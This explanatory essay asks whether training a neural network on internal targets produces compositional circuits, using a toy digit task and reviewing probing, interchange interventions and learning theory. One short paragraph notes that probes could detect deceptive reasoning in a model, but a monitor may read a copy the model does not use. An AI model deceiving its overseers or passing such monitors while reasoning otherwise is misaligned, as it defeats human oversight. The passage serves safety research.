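# Whether supervising internal representations can produce compositional circuits in neural networks

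## Features, circuits and what it means to supervise an internal representation

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a predicted word or a label. It does this in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The numbers that the layers produce for a given input are the network's activations, and the list at one point in the network is a hidden state. Activations change with every input, but weights stay fixed once training has ended.

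Training usually sets a target only for the output. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. This procedure doesn't specify what the hidden states should contain. Supervising an internal representation means adding a second target inside the network. The developer picks a hidden state and a value it should encode, such as a running sum in arithmetic, and trains the network until the state encodes that value. It remains an open question whether this training produces a mechanism that combines these values or only makes them readable.

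### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the word in research on the inner workings of networks: single neurons (the individual entries of a hidden state), directions, entries in a dictionary that a separate network has learned, and nodes of a circuit. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. If one fixed combination is large whenever the input contains something blue, and small when it doesn't, the network represents blue as a direction.

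In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed directions as the basic unit because single neurons are often ambiguous. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, they found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In a more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on what the network does with it. Under that definition, a value that researchers can read from a hidden state but that doesn't influence the output is not a feature. A wider definition that doesn't require a causal effect is more useful here, because the causal effect is what is in doubt.

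A circuit is a set of components in a network, together with the connections between them, that carries out a given computation. Olah and colleagues traced several in InceptionV1. In one, simple curve and line detectors feed more complex curve detectors, which feed circle detectors. In another, the network detects cars by combining wheel and window features. To check their understanding of the curve circuit, they set all its weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. A circuit is more than a list of features, because a network could have wheel and window features and still recognise cars mostly by the shine of the paint.

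### A small task with two solutions

A toy problem makes the difference concrete. The inputs a and b are digits from 0 to 9. Two fixed permutations, f and g, each replace a digit by another digit, and the answer is (f(a) + g(b)) mod 10, the last digit of the sum. Any two permutations will do, for instance these:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
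| f | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| g | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

For a = 3 and b = 5, the two intermediate values are 7 and 6, their sum is 13 and the answer is 3. The network trains on 80 of the 100 pairs, and the other 20 are held-out combinations. The experimenter chooses these 20 so that each digit appears in exactly two of them as a and exactly two as b. Every value of a and every value of b therefore still appears in eight training pairs. Suppose that (3, 5) is one of the held-out combinations.

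A network can fit the training data with a lookup table. Each of the 80 training pairs has its own unit, which fires only for that pair and whose outgoing weights produce the stored answer. This network makes no errors in training, but it has no entry for a held-out pair such as (3, 5), so its output there depends on incidental details of training. With ten possible answers, it should get about two of the 20 held-out pairs right.

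A compositional circuit instead has three parts. One computes f(a), another computes g(b), and the third adds the results and keeps the last digit. The first two parts need ten entries each. The part for f doesn't depend on b, so it still works even though 3 and 5 have not appeared together, and the circuit answers all 20 held-out pairs correctly.

The task loss on the 80 pairs is zero for both solutions, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Both kinds of solution occur in practice. Barez and colleagues review experiments on modular arithmetic, which is closely related to the digit task. Networks trained only on outputs first memorised the training set. Their accuracy on new inputs stayed near chance for many training steps and then rose sharply, an effect known as grokking. Analysis of the weights showed that a circuit based on trigonometric identities grew gradually while accuracy was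 still near chance, alongside memorising components that training later removed. Because training on outputs alone sometimes produces a general rule, a fair test of internal supervision must include a comparison with an output-only network given just as much training.

### Three tests for a compositional circuit

A compositional circuit computes intermediate values separately and combines them by a rule that also works on combinations not seen in training. Each of the three parts of this definition needs its own test.

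Separation is the hardest to test well. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then searched the trained weights for a small subset that could detect "inside" but not "touching", and deleted it. The deletion should mostly damage detection of "inside" if the network computes the two properties in separate places, but damage both equally if it stores whole templates. Many of the vision and language models they examined contained such subsets, though in most the division wasn't clean. In the digit task, the experimenter could hold the output of the f part constant. The network would then get most answers wrong, but changing b from 5 to 1 should still raise its answer by 2, because g(5) is 6 and g(1) is 8.

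The test of causal use replaces one internal state with another. For example, we can run the network on (3, 5) and again on (8, 1), copy the state that is supposed to carry f(a) from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. Since f(8) is 2, the answer should now be 2 + 6 = 8 instead of 3. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a score called interchange accuracy, which is the share of such replacements after which the network's output matches what the intended algorithm would give. A lookup table of the kind above should fail, because none of its states represents f(a) separately from b. Another common check is to erase a value, but this is weaker evidence when the output doesn't change, since that may only mean the network keeps a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

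For the third part, the experimenter scores the network on the 20 held-out pairs. This test is the easiest to run and the most widely used, but it is informative only alongside the other two, because a good score does not establish which intermediate values the network computes. A poor score does not prove that the parts are missing, either. Lepori and colleagues describe a system that represents colour and shape separately but still labels a blue circle red because it treats blue as very unlikely. With only 20 pairs, pure guessing gets five or more right about 4 per cent of the time, so a score in that range on a single split of the data proves little.

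### Reading a value and training it in

Debates about internal supervision often conflate interventions that change different weights. The mildest is the probe, a small model trained to predict a value from the activations of a network whose weights are frozen. A linear probe computes ŷ = Wh + c from a hidden state h, and training adjusts only W and c. If the probe succeeds, the value can be decoded from h, but that is not by itself evidence for any of the three properties above.

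The digit task shows how weak decodability can be. Suppose the network's input encodes the digit a as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. A linear probe can map the code for 3 to the label 7, the code for 8 to the label 2, and so on for the whole table of f. It then reads f(a) without error from the raw input, before any layer has computed anything, and it would do the same in a lookup-table network that keeps a copy of a. Barez and colleagues describe a safeguard called the control task, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Here a random permutation of the digits is as easy to decode as f, so the difference is zero, which shows that the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network computed f.

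A probe loss uses the same small model but unfreezes the network. It is an extra training loss that makes a value predictable from a hidden state by changing the network's own weights. Geiger and colleagues, who use the name multi-task training, draw the line in the same place: ordinary probing leaves the target model alone, and multi-task training lets the probe's errors alter it. Write θ_up for the weights upstream of the supervised hidden state (in the layers before it), θ_down for the weights downstream (in the layers after it) and φ for the weights of the probe. The general form is then

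$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{up}}, \theta_{\text{down}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{int}}(\theta_{\text{up}}, \varphi)$$

where the coefficient λ sets how much the internal target counts. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. In the digit task the internal loss could be the error in predicting f(a) from one half of a hidden state and g(b) from the other.

The variables inside the brackets show where each term acts. For the three groups of weights the gradients are

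$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}} + \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{int}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{up}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{down}}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{down}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{int}}}{\partial \varphi}$$

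The task loss trains all the weights, but the probe loss directly trains only those upstream of the supervised representation. In the digit task, the adder is downstream, so a probe loss on f(a) and g(b) shapes the two values but does not directly train the part that has to combine them. It can still affect that part indirectly, because the downstream weights now train on different activations. Much of the dispute is about how much this indirect effect helps.

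Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give a worked case in which a probe loss made a large difference. The transformer is the architecture behind current language models, and a small one with two layers, trained only on problems and answers, solved fewer than 1 per cent of multiplications of two four-digit numbers. A twelve-layer version did no better. The researchers then picked an intermediate value for each digit of the answer. For position k it is

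$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

that is, the sum of the digit products that belong to that column plus the carry r from the column before. They attached linear readouts to two components in the second layer, trained them to predict this value with a squared-error loss, and added that loss to the usual one with a coefficient λ. The two-layer network then reached 99 per cent. Their training set of 80,800 problems covers fewer than one in a thousand of the possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so a lookup table cannot explain the result.

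In this experiment, the last digit of ĉ_k is already the digit of the answer, so the network does nearly all the work of multiplying digits and adding columns upstream of the supervised value, where the probe loss acts directly. In the digit task, a probe loss on f(a) and g(b) would leave the network to combine them downstream of the supervised values. Success with multiplication is therefore good evidence that a probe loss can help a network compute the supervised value, but much weaker evidence that supervising the components of a computation makes a network combine them.

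### Supervising routes and consequences

Some methods set a target for something other than the content of a hidden state. Attention is the mechanism by which a network, at each step, gives every input position a weight and reads mainly from the positions with high weights. Hupkes, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance*, supervised these weights. For each step t of the output the designer names one input position, p_t, that the network should read. The extra loss, averaged over the T steps, is then

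$$L_{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log \hat{a}_t(p_t)$$

where â_t(p_t) is the share of its attention that the network gives to that position at step t. The loss falls to zero when all the attention goes there. The target prescribes where the network should look and leaves open what it should compute from what it finds there. In the digit task it would direct one part to read only a and another to read only b.

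Their main experiment is close to the digit task, except that the functions apply one after the other. Eight random tables each map three-bit strings to three-bit strings, and the network has to apply two tables in a row. The researchers left eight of the 64 possible two-table combinations out of training. Across a wide range of network sizes, the unguided networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but never averaged more than 30 per cent on the withheld material. The guided networks, whose attention was supervised, generalised well to the missing combinations. Both groups were trained to output the intermediate string as part of their answer, but only the guided group learned the rule. These were small recurrent networks, which are an older design than the transformer, and the intermediate string was a target at the output instead of in a hidden state. Even so, the comparison gives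 reason to doubt that a label for the intermediate value is enough.

Counterfactual training, mainly as interchange intervention training, turns the test of causal use into a training objective. It swaps an internal state between two inputs and trains the network to give the answer that the intended algorithm would give after the same swap. The loss is computed at the output, so its gradient passes through the downstream weights first and then reaches the upstream weights through the computations on both inputs.

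| Intervention | What has a target | Weights of the network that the extra loss reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a frozen network | The probe's prediction | None |
| Probe loss | The value in a hidden state | Upstream only |
| Attention supervision | Where the network reads from | Those that determine the attention pattern |
| Counterfactual training | The output after a swap | Downstream and upstream |

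### Why the answer matters

Olah and colleagues reasoned that researchers who understand the features in two neighbouring layers should be able to understand the weights between them. Internal supervision might offer interpretability a bigger shortcut. If specifying the features also determined the mechanism, a developer could choose the intermediate values in advance, train the network to represent them, and know the circuit without reverse-engineering the finished network.

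Safety monitoring is the application that would benefit most if supervised values could be shown to drive a model's output. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may detect deceptive reasoning in a model, but that checking whether the detection is a false alarm requires intervening on the model's internals. If supervision only makes a value readable, the monitor may be reading a copy that the rest of the computation doesn't use, and a developer who deliberately trained the model to produce that copy would trust it too much.

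The motive on the training side is more practical. Networks often learn the parts of a task but fail on new arrangements of them. A language model may, for example, have learned two facts but be unable to combine them into an answer. More data or a larger model does not always help, but training the network on extra targets sometimes does. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports an example with targets at the output. The task was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions, and the network also had to predict two additional sequences that reflect the structure of the command. On one split of the data, it translated about 16 per cent of the novel commands correctly when trained with only the first additional sequence, and all of them when trained with both. Developers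 would like to know whether a well-chosen target inside the network can do the same for tasks where writing out the intermediate steps is slow, expensive or impossible.

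## What theory says a loss on internal representations can and cannot do

Only the task loss directly trains the weights downstream of a supervised hidden state. Those weights can therefore learn any function that gives the right answers in training, even one that does not use the part of the state that carries the supervised value.

This separation also helps training, because early layers can learn from an intermediate target while later ones still produce noise. The gradient from that target does not depend on whether the downstream computation is correct. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), a study of how transformers learn long chains of dependencies, states this as a proposition about models trained to write out their intermediate steps.

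The argument also depends on the upstream and downstream weights being distinct. In a recurrent network, or a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, the same weights operate before and after the supervised state, so a probe loss also changes the later computation.

### A memorising network with zero loss

The digit task shows how little the two losses constrain the network. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 100 units. Ten hold f(a), one for each possible value, ten hold g(b) in the same way, and the other 80 are the pair units of the lookup table. If (3, 1) is a training pair, its unit computes max(0, x₃ + z₁ − 1), where x₃ is 1 if a = 3 and z₁ is 1 if b = 1, so it outputs 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. The output layer uses only the pair units, so the twenty units that hold f(a) and g(b) don't affect the answer. The stored answer for (3, 1) is 5, the last digit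 of 7 + 8.

With squared error, both losses are exactly zero. The probe recovers f(a) and g(b) perfectly on all 100 pairs, because those twenty units respond the same way whether or not a pair was in the training set. But on a held-out pair such as (3, 5), all 80 pair units are inactive, so the network's held-out accuracy is at chance, 10 per cent.

Swapping f(a) between inputs leads to the same conclusion. If we run the network on (3, 1) and replace f(3) = 7 with f(8) = 2, the intended algorithm computes 2 + 8 = 10 and answers 0, but this network still answers 5. Across all swaps between training pairs, its output matches the intended algorithm's only when both pairs have the same a, so that the swap changes nothing. This happens one time in ten, which gives the network an interchange accuracy of 10%.

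A larger λ would not help, because it multiplies a loss that is already zero. Adding probe labels for the 20 held-out pairs would not help either, because the probe already gets them right. All gradients are zero at this solution, so gradient descent would stay there. Counterfactual training would move the network away from it, because the counterfactual loss is high on these swaps. Zero loss on all of them would guarantee that the output responds to f(a) as intended.

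The construction proves that the losses permit memorisation, but not that training produces it. When the hidden state already contains f(a) and g(b), learning to use them may be easier than learning 80 pair units. That depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the length of training, none of which appears in the loss.

### Operands and combined values

In the digit task, f(a) and g(b) are operands that the network still has to combine. A developer could instead supervise their sum, which ranges from 0 to 18. Whether this forces the upstream layers to combine anything depends on the probe. A linear probe can already read f(a) and g(b) from the raw input, and if it predicts the sum as a single number, it can also do the addition itself.

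A stricter target has nineteen values, one for each possible sum, with 1 for the correct sum and 0 for the rest. If the operands are encoded separately as f(a) and g(b), a linear probe can only produce outputs of the form p(f(a)) + q(g(b)). The output for the sum 1 should be 0 for the operand pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the targets total 0 over the first two pairs and 2 over the last two. But the probe's outputs have the same total over both, p(f(0)) + p(f(1)) + q(g(0)) + q(g(1)), so no choice of p and q works. These four pairs form a rectangle in the grid of operands, and the 80 training pairs always contain hundreds of rectangles that lead to the same contradiction. The probe loss therefore can't reach zero until the upstream layers compute something that depends on both operands jointly.

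They can still do this by memorising 80 sums. Each pair unit switches on the unit for its stored sum, 15 for (3, 1), and the output layer only needs a table from nineteen sums to their last digits. The pair (3, 5) again activates nothing. Memorisation now happens before the supervised state, so the probe can detect it. The probe fails on held-out pairs, whereas it was perfect on them when the targets were operands.

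In exchange, the swap test becomes less informative, because this network passes every swap between training pairs even though it looks up all its sums. For example, if (8, 1) is also a training pair, copying its sum, 10, into the run on (3, 1) changes the answer from 5 to 0, as the intended algorithm requires.

Labels also need more care, because labeling the sum of a held-out pair reveals the answer. An experimenter can still label the operands on all 100 pairs without revealing how to combine them.

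Still, supervising a combined value sends the gradient of the probe loss to the weights that do the combining, and this seems to help networks. Bai and colleagues used targets of this kind for multiplication, and their model developed attention patterns similar to those of a model trained by gradually removing its written-out steps. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) compares ways of training transformers on tree-shaped problems. Transformers with a target only at the root learned a shortcut that ignores input order, and marking the branches in the input did not improve their accuracy. With the marks and an extra loss on the value of each subtree, accuracy reached 99.96 per cent at depth three and 99.36 per cent at depth four.

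### Tasks that end-to-end training cannot learn

A network can memorise the digit task because there are only 80 pairs to store. In tasks with an astronomically large number of possible inputs, the bigger problem is that end-to-end training, which uses only final answers, may find no solution at all. The theoretical case for intermediate targets comes from these tasks.

An early argument concerned the amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compared a driving system trained as one network with a system of separately built modules. Checking that a whole system fails with probability below ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Modules can need far fewer if an accident requires several errors at once. Suppose a failure needs T events z_1, …, z_T to coincide, and that the earlier events raise the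 probability of each later one by at most a factor c. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le c^{T} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

If three events each have a probability of around one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Nobody could verify a rate that low by testing the system as a whole.

This result concerns how many examples separate modules need, and does not involve gradients or hidden states. It also doesn't address whether working modules compose correctly. The bound for the full system includes the probability that the system fails even though every module works, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume this is close to zero. In the memorising network above, the parts for f and g always work, but the answer is wrong on about 18 of the 100 pairs.

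Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned to the gradient. Their main example is parity: the input is d bits, and the network must say whether the number of ones in some unknown subset of them is odd or even. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the corresponding targets are uncorrelated with each other. For a family H of uncorrelated targets, they prove that

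$$\text{Var}_{h \in H}\big[\nabla F_h(w)\big] \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|H|}$$

where F_h is the expected loss when h is the true target, and G(w) bounds how strongly the network's output reacts to its weights w. The left side measures how much the gradient depends on which target is the true one. At d = 30 it is at most about a billionth of G², so the gradient points in almost the same direction whatever the answer is. The bound holds for every architecture, and in their experiments a small network did no better than guessing at around that size.

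Their second experiment is closer to internal supervision. Each input is a set of k small images of a line, and the target is the parity of the number of lines that slope one way. One network scores each image, and a second network combines the k scores. The end-to-end version was trained only on the final parity. The other version also had a loss on each image's score, which amounts to a probe loss on the operands. This version learned much faster, and as k grew the end-to-end version stopped making progress, even with 20,000 training steps against the other version's 2,500. So supervising operands can be enough when the downstream network can learn the combining step from the answers. But they did not withhold any combinations of slopes, so the result does not show whether the second network learned a rule that extends to unseen combinations.

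Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate targets make training succeed. They analysed a wide recurrent network that reads d bits, then outputs a series of sub-results followed by the answer. The network receives the correct earlier sub-results as inputs during training but uses its own at test time. For parity over an unknown half of the bits, the sub-results form a binary tree, starting with the parities of pairs of relevant bits and ending with the parity of all the relevant bits.

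The proof works because each sub-result depends on only two earlier entries and can be written as a degree-two polynomial of them. A known convergence theorem for recurrent networks covers functions this simple. The number of training steps grows polynomially with sequence length but exponentially with the number of entries each sub-result depends on. The probability of a wrong answer at test time is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual sub-results.

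With sub-results as targets, the number of updates needed is therefore polynomial in d, whereas full gradient descent without them needs exponentially many. The positive result extends to every function computable in polynomial time, since such a function breaks down into logic gates with few inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned from answers alone in polynomial time. Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, on parity. It learned the 32-bit version easily when given sub-results, but failed to learn it in over two million steps without them.

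This theorem does not cover probe losses. In its setting, the network outputs the sub-results and reads them back in as clean inputs, whereas later layers may not use a supervised hidden state. Every combining step also has its own target, so the proof never relies on an unsupervised part of the network to combine supervised values. Finally, the analysed network trains only its recurrent weights and reuses them at each step, while a standard transformer has different weights in each layer.

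### Data or computation

More recent proofs suggest that without intermediate targets, the main obstacle is computation rather than too little data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learners given all T steps of a computation with learners given only its result. It assumes that the rule for a single step comes from a class of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. Under this assumption, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with T for learners given every step, and grows at most linearly with T for learners given only the result.

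*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) bounds the gap directly. If m_CoT(ε) is the number of examples needed to reach error ε with all M binary steps visible, and m_e2e(ε) the number with only the last step visible, then

$$m_{\text{e2e}}(\varepsilon) \le \frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\Big(1 + m_{\text{CoT}}(\varepsilon/24)\Big)$$

But the learner in the proof is too slow to be practical. It trains on every possible assignment of intermediate labels to its n examples, which takes 2^(nM) training runs, and then uses fresh final answers to choose among the results. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that for a linear classifier applied repeatedly to its own output, learning from final answers is computationally hard under standard assumptions, even where the single step can be learned efficiently.

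Intermediate targets can also make a problem harder. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs rules that are hard to learn as single steps but always produce the same result after two steps, so a learner that has to predict only the result needs no data. *Position* (2025), a paper on functions built from simple parts, points out that it is still unknown how many targets are enough, and of what kind. For parity, Wies and colleagues used on the order of d sub-results and could not say whether a fixed number would be enough.

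### A transformer that provably learns to compose

The theory closest to a probe loss in a transformer comes from Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. In their task the network starts from one of N elements, x, and applies 2k permutations to it in turn:

$$f_\pi(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

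The permutations σ are part of the input and change from one example to the next. The permutations π are fixed and hidden, like the tables f and g in the digit task, so the network has to store them in its weights.

The negative result concerns statistical-query learners, a standard model of gradient descent in which the learner receives only averages over the data, up to some tolerance. If trained only on complete k-fold answers, such a learner needs N^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance as fine as N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means growth at least proportional to k. In practice, its running time or data set must grow exponentially with k, even though roughly kN examples contain enough information to identify π.

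If the results after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k rounds are also targets, however, a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers learns the task from about k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds whether the targets arrive in order of difficulty or all at once. Each target has its own readout, and the starting weights tie the readout for each length to a particular layer, so the method is close to a probe loss on combined values. For this architecture, the intermediate targets provably lead to a compositional circuit. The first layer learns the hidden permutations, and each later layer learns to use the result of one block of rounds to look up the result of the next. The guarantee covers every possible input, even if training included only a tiny fraction of them.

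But the architecture allows almost no other solution. Each layer has one attention head and no feed-forward part, and k is a power of two. Wang and colleagues also fix the matrices that copy information, so that each layer writes its result into a reserved slot that the next layer reads. These matrices contain no information about π, but they determine where the intermediate results go. If they started at zero, their expected gradient would also be zero, so training from that point would require some further change to the setup. The network has no counterpart to the memorising solution's 80 pair units, which the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer could easily contain.

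Wang and colleagues trained a standard transformer on the four-fold task. It learned the task from 100,000 examples that mixed one-, two- and four-fold problems, but failed when trained only on four-fold problems. The easier one- and two-fold targets were ordinary outputs on separate examples.

The guarantees for learning from intermediate steps usually assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Held-out combinations violate this assumption. In the digit task, the 20 held-out pairs have probability zero during training, so a network that memorises the other 80 has zero error on the training distribution, which is all that such a guarantee requires.

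In a small test outside the training distribution, *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) trained transformers to track a sheet of paper through one to four folds, then tested them on five to eight. A probe loss on the exact state of the sheet after each fold raised the share of fully correct answers only from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent. Rotary position codes, which represent the distance between tokens instead of their absolute position, raised it to 65.1 per cent, and adding the probe loss to them raised it to 66.7 per cent. Almost the entire gain came from the architecture, even though the supervised states were combined values. In the largest of three model sizes, however, the probe loss added eight percentage points on top of the rotary codes, and it helped in all five runs.

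### What a kernel model can do with the right features

Suppose the supervision works and the hidden state encodes f(a) and g(b) separately. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyzes what a simple downstream learner does with such a representation. The learner is a kernel model, which keeps its features fixed and trains only a linear readout. Very wide networks behave like kernel models when training barely changes their internal features. A kernel model's output on a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs.

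The inputs in their theory are compositionally structured, which means that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Separate codes for f(a) and g(b) satisfy this condition. An unseen pair (a, b) shares at most one component with any training pair. Write k₀ and k₁ for the similarity of inputs that share no component or one, and α_i for the learned weight of training pair i. The output on the unseen pair is then

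$$F(a,b) = k_0\sum_i \alpha_i + (k_1 - k_0)\Big(\sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\alpha_i + \sum_{i:\,b_i = b}\alpha_i\Big)$$

One of the sums in the bracket depends only on a and the other only on b. On training pairs, the output has a third term, F₁₂(a, b), which is specific to the combination and lets the model fit any training data. This term is missing on unseen pairs, so the output is additive. The general theorem covers any number of components. The model adds up one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training.

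In the digit task, an additive model could extend to new pairs if the target were the plain number f(a) + g(b), but it can't do so when the target is the last digit of that sum. The operands (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give 0, while (0, 5) and (5, 0) both give 5. By the same argument as for the linear probe, an additive score for the answer 0 has the same total over the first two pairs as over the last two, and so does the score for the answer 5. The answer 0 therefore can't score higher than the answer 5 on both of the first two pairs and lower on both of the last two. A kernel model with perfect operands could fit all 80 training pairs and still be unable to express the rule.

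Other tasks divide in the same way. A kernel model can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because it can give each item a rank and compare ranks by subtraction. However, it cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C, because whether two items belong to the same class is not a sum of one value per item. It can handle some rules that look more complicated, such as one in which a context signal determines which of two features decides the category. If training has covered each feature in each context, the model can add up values for those pairings and apply the rule to new combinations of features.

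Even then, success depends on how the model distributes its weights. Gradient descent gives kernel models the readout with the smallest total squared weight, and this solution spreads the work over all the available features, including those specific to one combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the result a memorisation leak. In their addition task the two components stand for numbers between −4 and 4, and training covers only the pairs in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of p values with mean zero. Let S be the share of the representation devoted to each single component, which is ½ if the model has no features for combinations. On unseen pairs the model outputs the true sum times

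$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

If training covers only pairs that include a zero, then p = 1. With S = 0.4, combinations take up a fifth of the representation and m is ⅔, so the model predicts about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. Random nonlinear layers create features for combinations automatically, which makes the pair units of the memorising network look less contrived. In the limit of infinite depth, random ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero, represent only combinations, so the model becomes a lookup table.

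A second failure occurs in the hardest version of the context task, where context alone predicts two thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models use this shortcut, memorise the remaining cases and get every held-out combination wrong, even though they can represent the correct rule.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of both tasks. For addition, the networks' average predictions on unseen pairs were again compressed towards zero, though mostly less so when training included more combinations. On the hardest context task, all three architectures did worse than chance. The theory thus applies beyond its idealised models, at least for tasks that an additive rule can solve.

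The limits of additive models do not apply to trained transformers in general, because transformers' downstream layers can learn new features instead of only reweighting old ones. In the experiments that Barez and colleagues review, the trigonometric circuit for modular addition implements the kind of rule that an additive model cannot express. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), small two-layer transformers also got withheld patterns right where similarity-based methods on the raw input provably score zero. Those results come from the six runs that exceeded 95 per cent on the withheld patterns, so they show that such learning is possible but give little indication of how often it happens.

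## What probes of trained networks reveal about composition

To find out whether a network trained only on outputs has learned a lookup table or a compositional circuit, researchers freeze its weights and examine its hidden states. They probe for values, and they also erase values or delete weights to see what the network uses.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the vector that ELMo, a language model, gives it. For the control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt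 and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its part-of-speech accuracy minus its accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags but 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. They may have been more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

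Other researchers dispute the design of these controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, whereas the control task gives it one tag everywhere and so rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

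Even a perfectly selective probe would not establish use, as the memorising network for the digit task shows.

### Erasing a value

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property from the hidden state. For example, they removed part-of-speech information, passed the altered state to the layer that predicts a word, and measured how the predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy does not mean that a network uses the property for its main task.

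Erasure can also give false positives. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer to compute (a² + b) mod 113, the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. The task doesn't require b², but a linear probe decoded b² with 100 per cent accuracy, and erasing b² lowered the network's accuracy on the task. Erasing a², which the task does require, cut accuracy to near zero throughout training, even before the network had built a circuit for computing a². A linear probe can read either square from the network's representation of the number itself, so erasing the square destroys that representation too.

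The digit task has the same problem. Since f is a permutation, f(a) identifies a. Erasing everything a linear probe could use to predict f(a) would therefore also erase a simple code for a, and a lookup table would fail even though it never computes f(a). So a drop in accuracy after erasure doesn't show that the network computes f(a).

### Searching for a circuit that computes the value

Lepori and colleagues propose an alternative, circuit probing, which looks for a computation instead of a readable value. They freeze the network and search one attention or feed-forward block for a small set of neurons whose combined output depends on the hypothesised value. If that value is a², inputs with the same a² should produce similar outputs, and inputs with different a² should produce different ones. To check the result, they store one example output for each value and classify new inputs by the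 nearest stored output.

This method found a² but not b². Its accuracy on b² was 54.9 per cent. Chance is 50 per cent, because two numbers share each square and the stored example comes from only one of them. Accuracy on a² passed 90 per cent before epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the network only began to generalise almost perfectly at epoch 17,500. The linear probe decoded a² nearly perfectly from very early in training, so its accuracy did not show when the circuit formed.

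Ordinary probes were more useful on a second task, (a² − b²) mod 113. A network can solve it by subtracting the squares or by multiplying a + b by a − b. Linear and nonlinear probes both decoded the squares almost perfectly but failed to decode a + b and a − b. Decoding the squares is weak evidence that the network subtracts them, since a probe can read them from a and b themselves. The failure on a + b and a − b is better evidence against the second method, because a network that used it would have to compute both.

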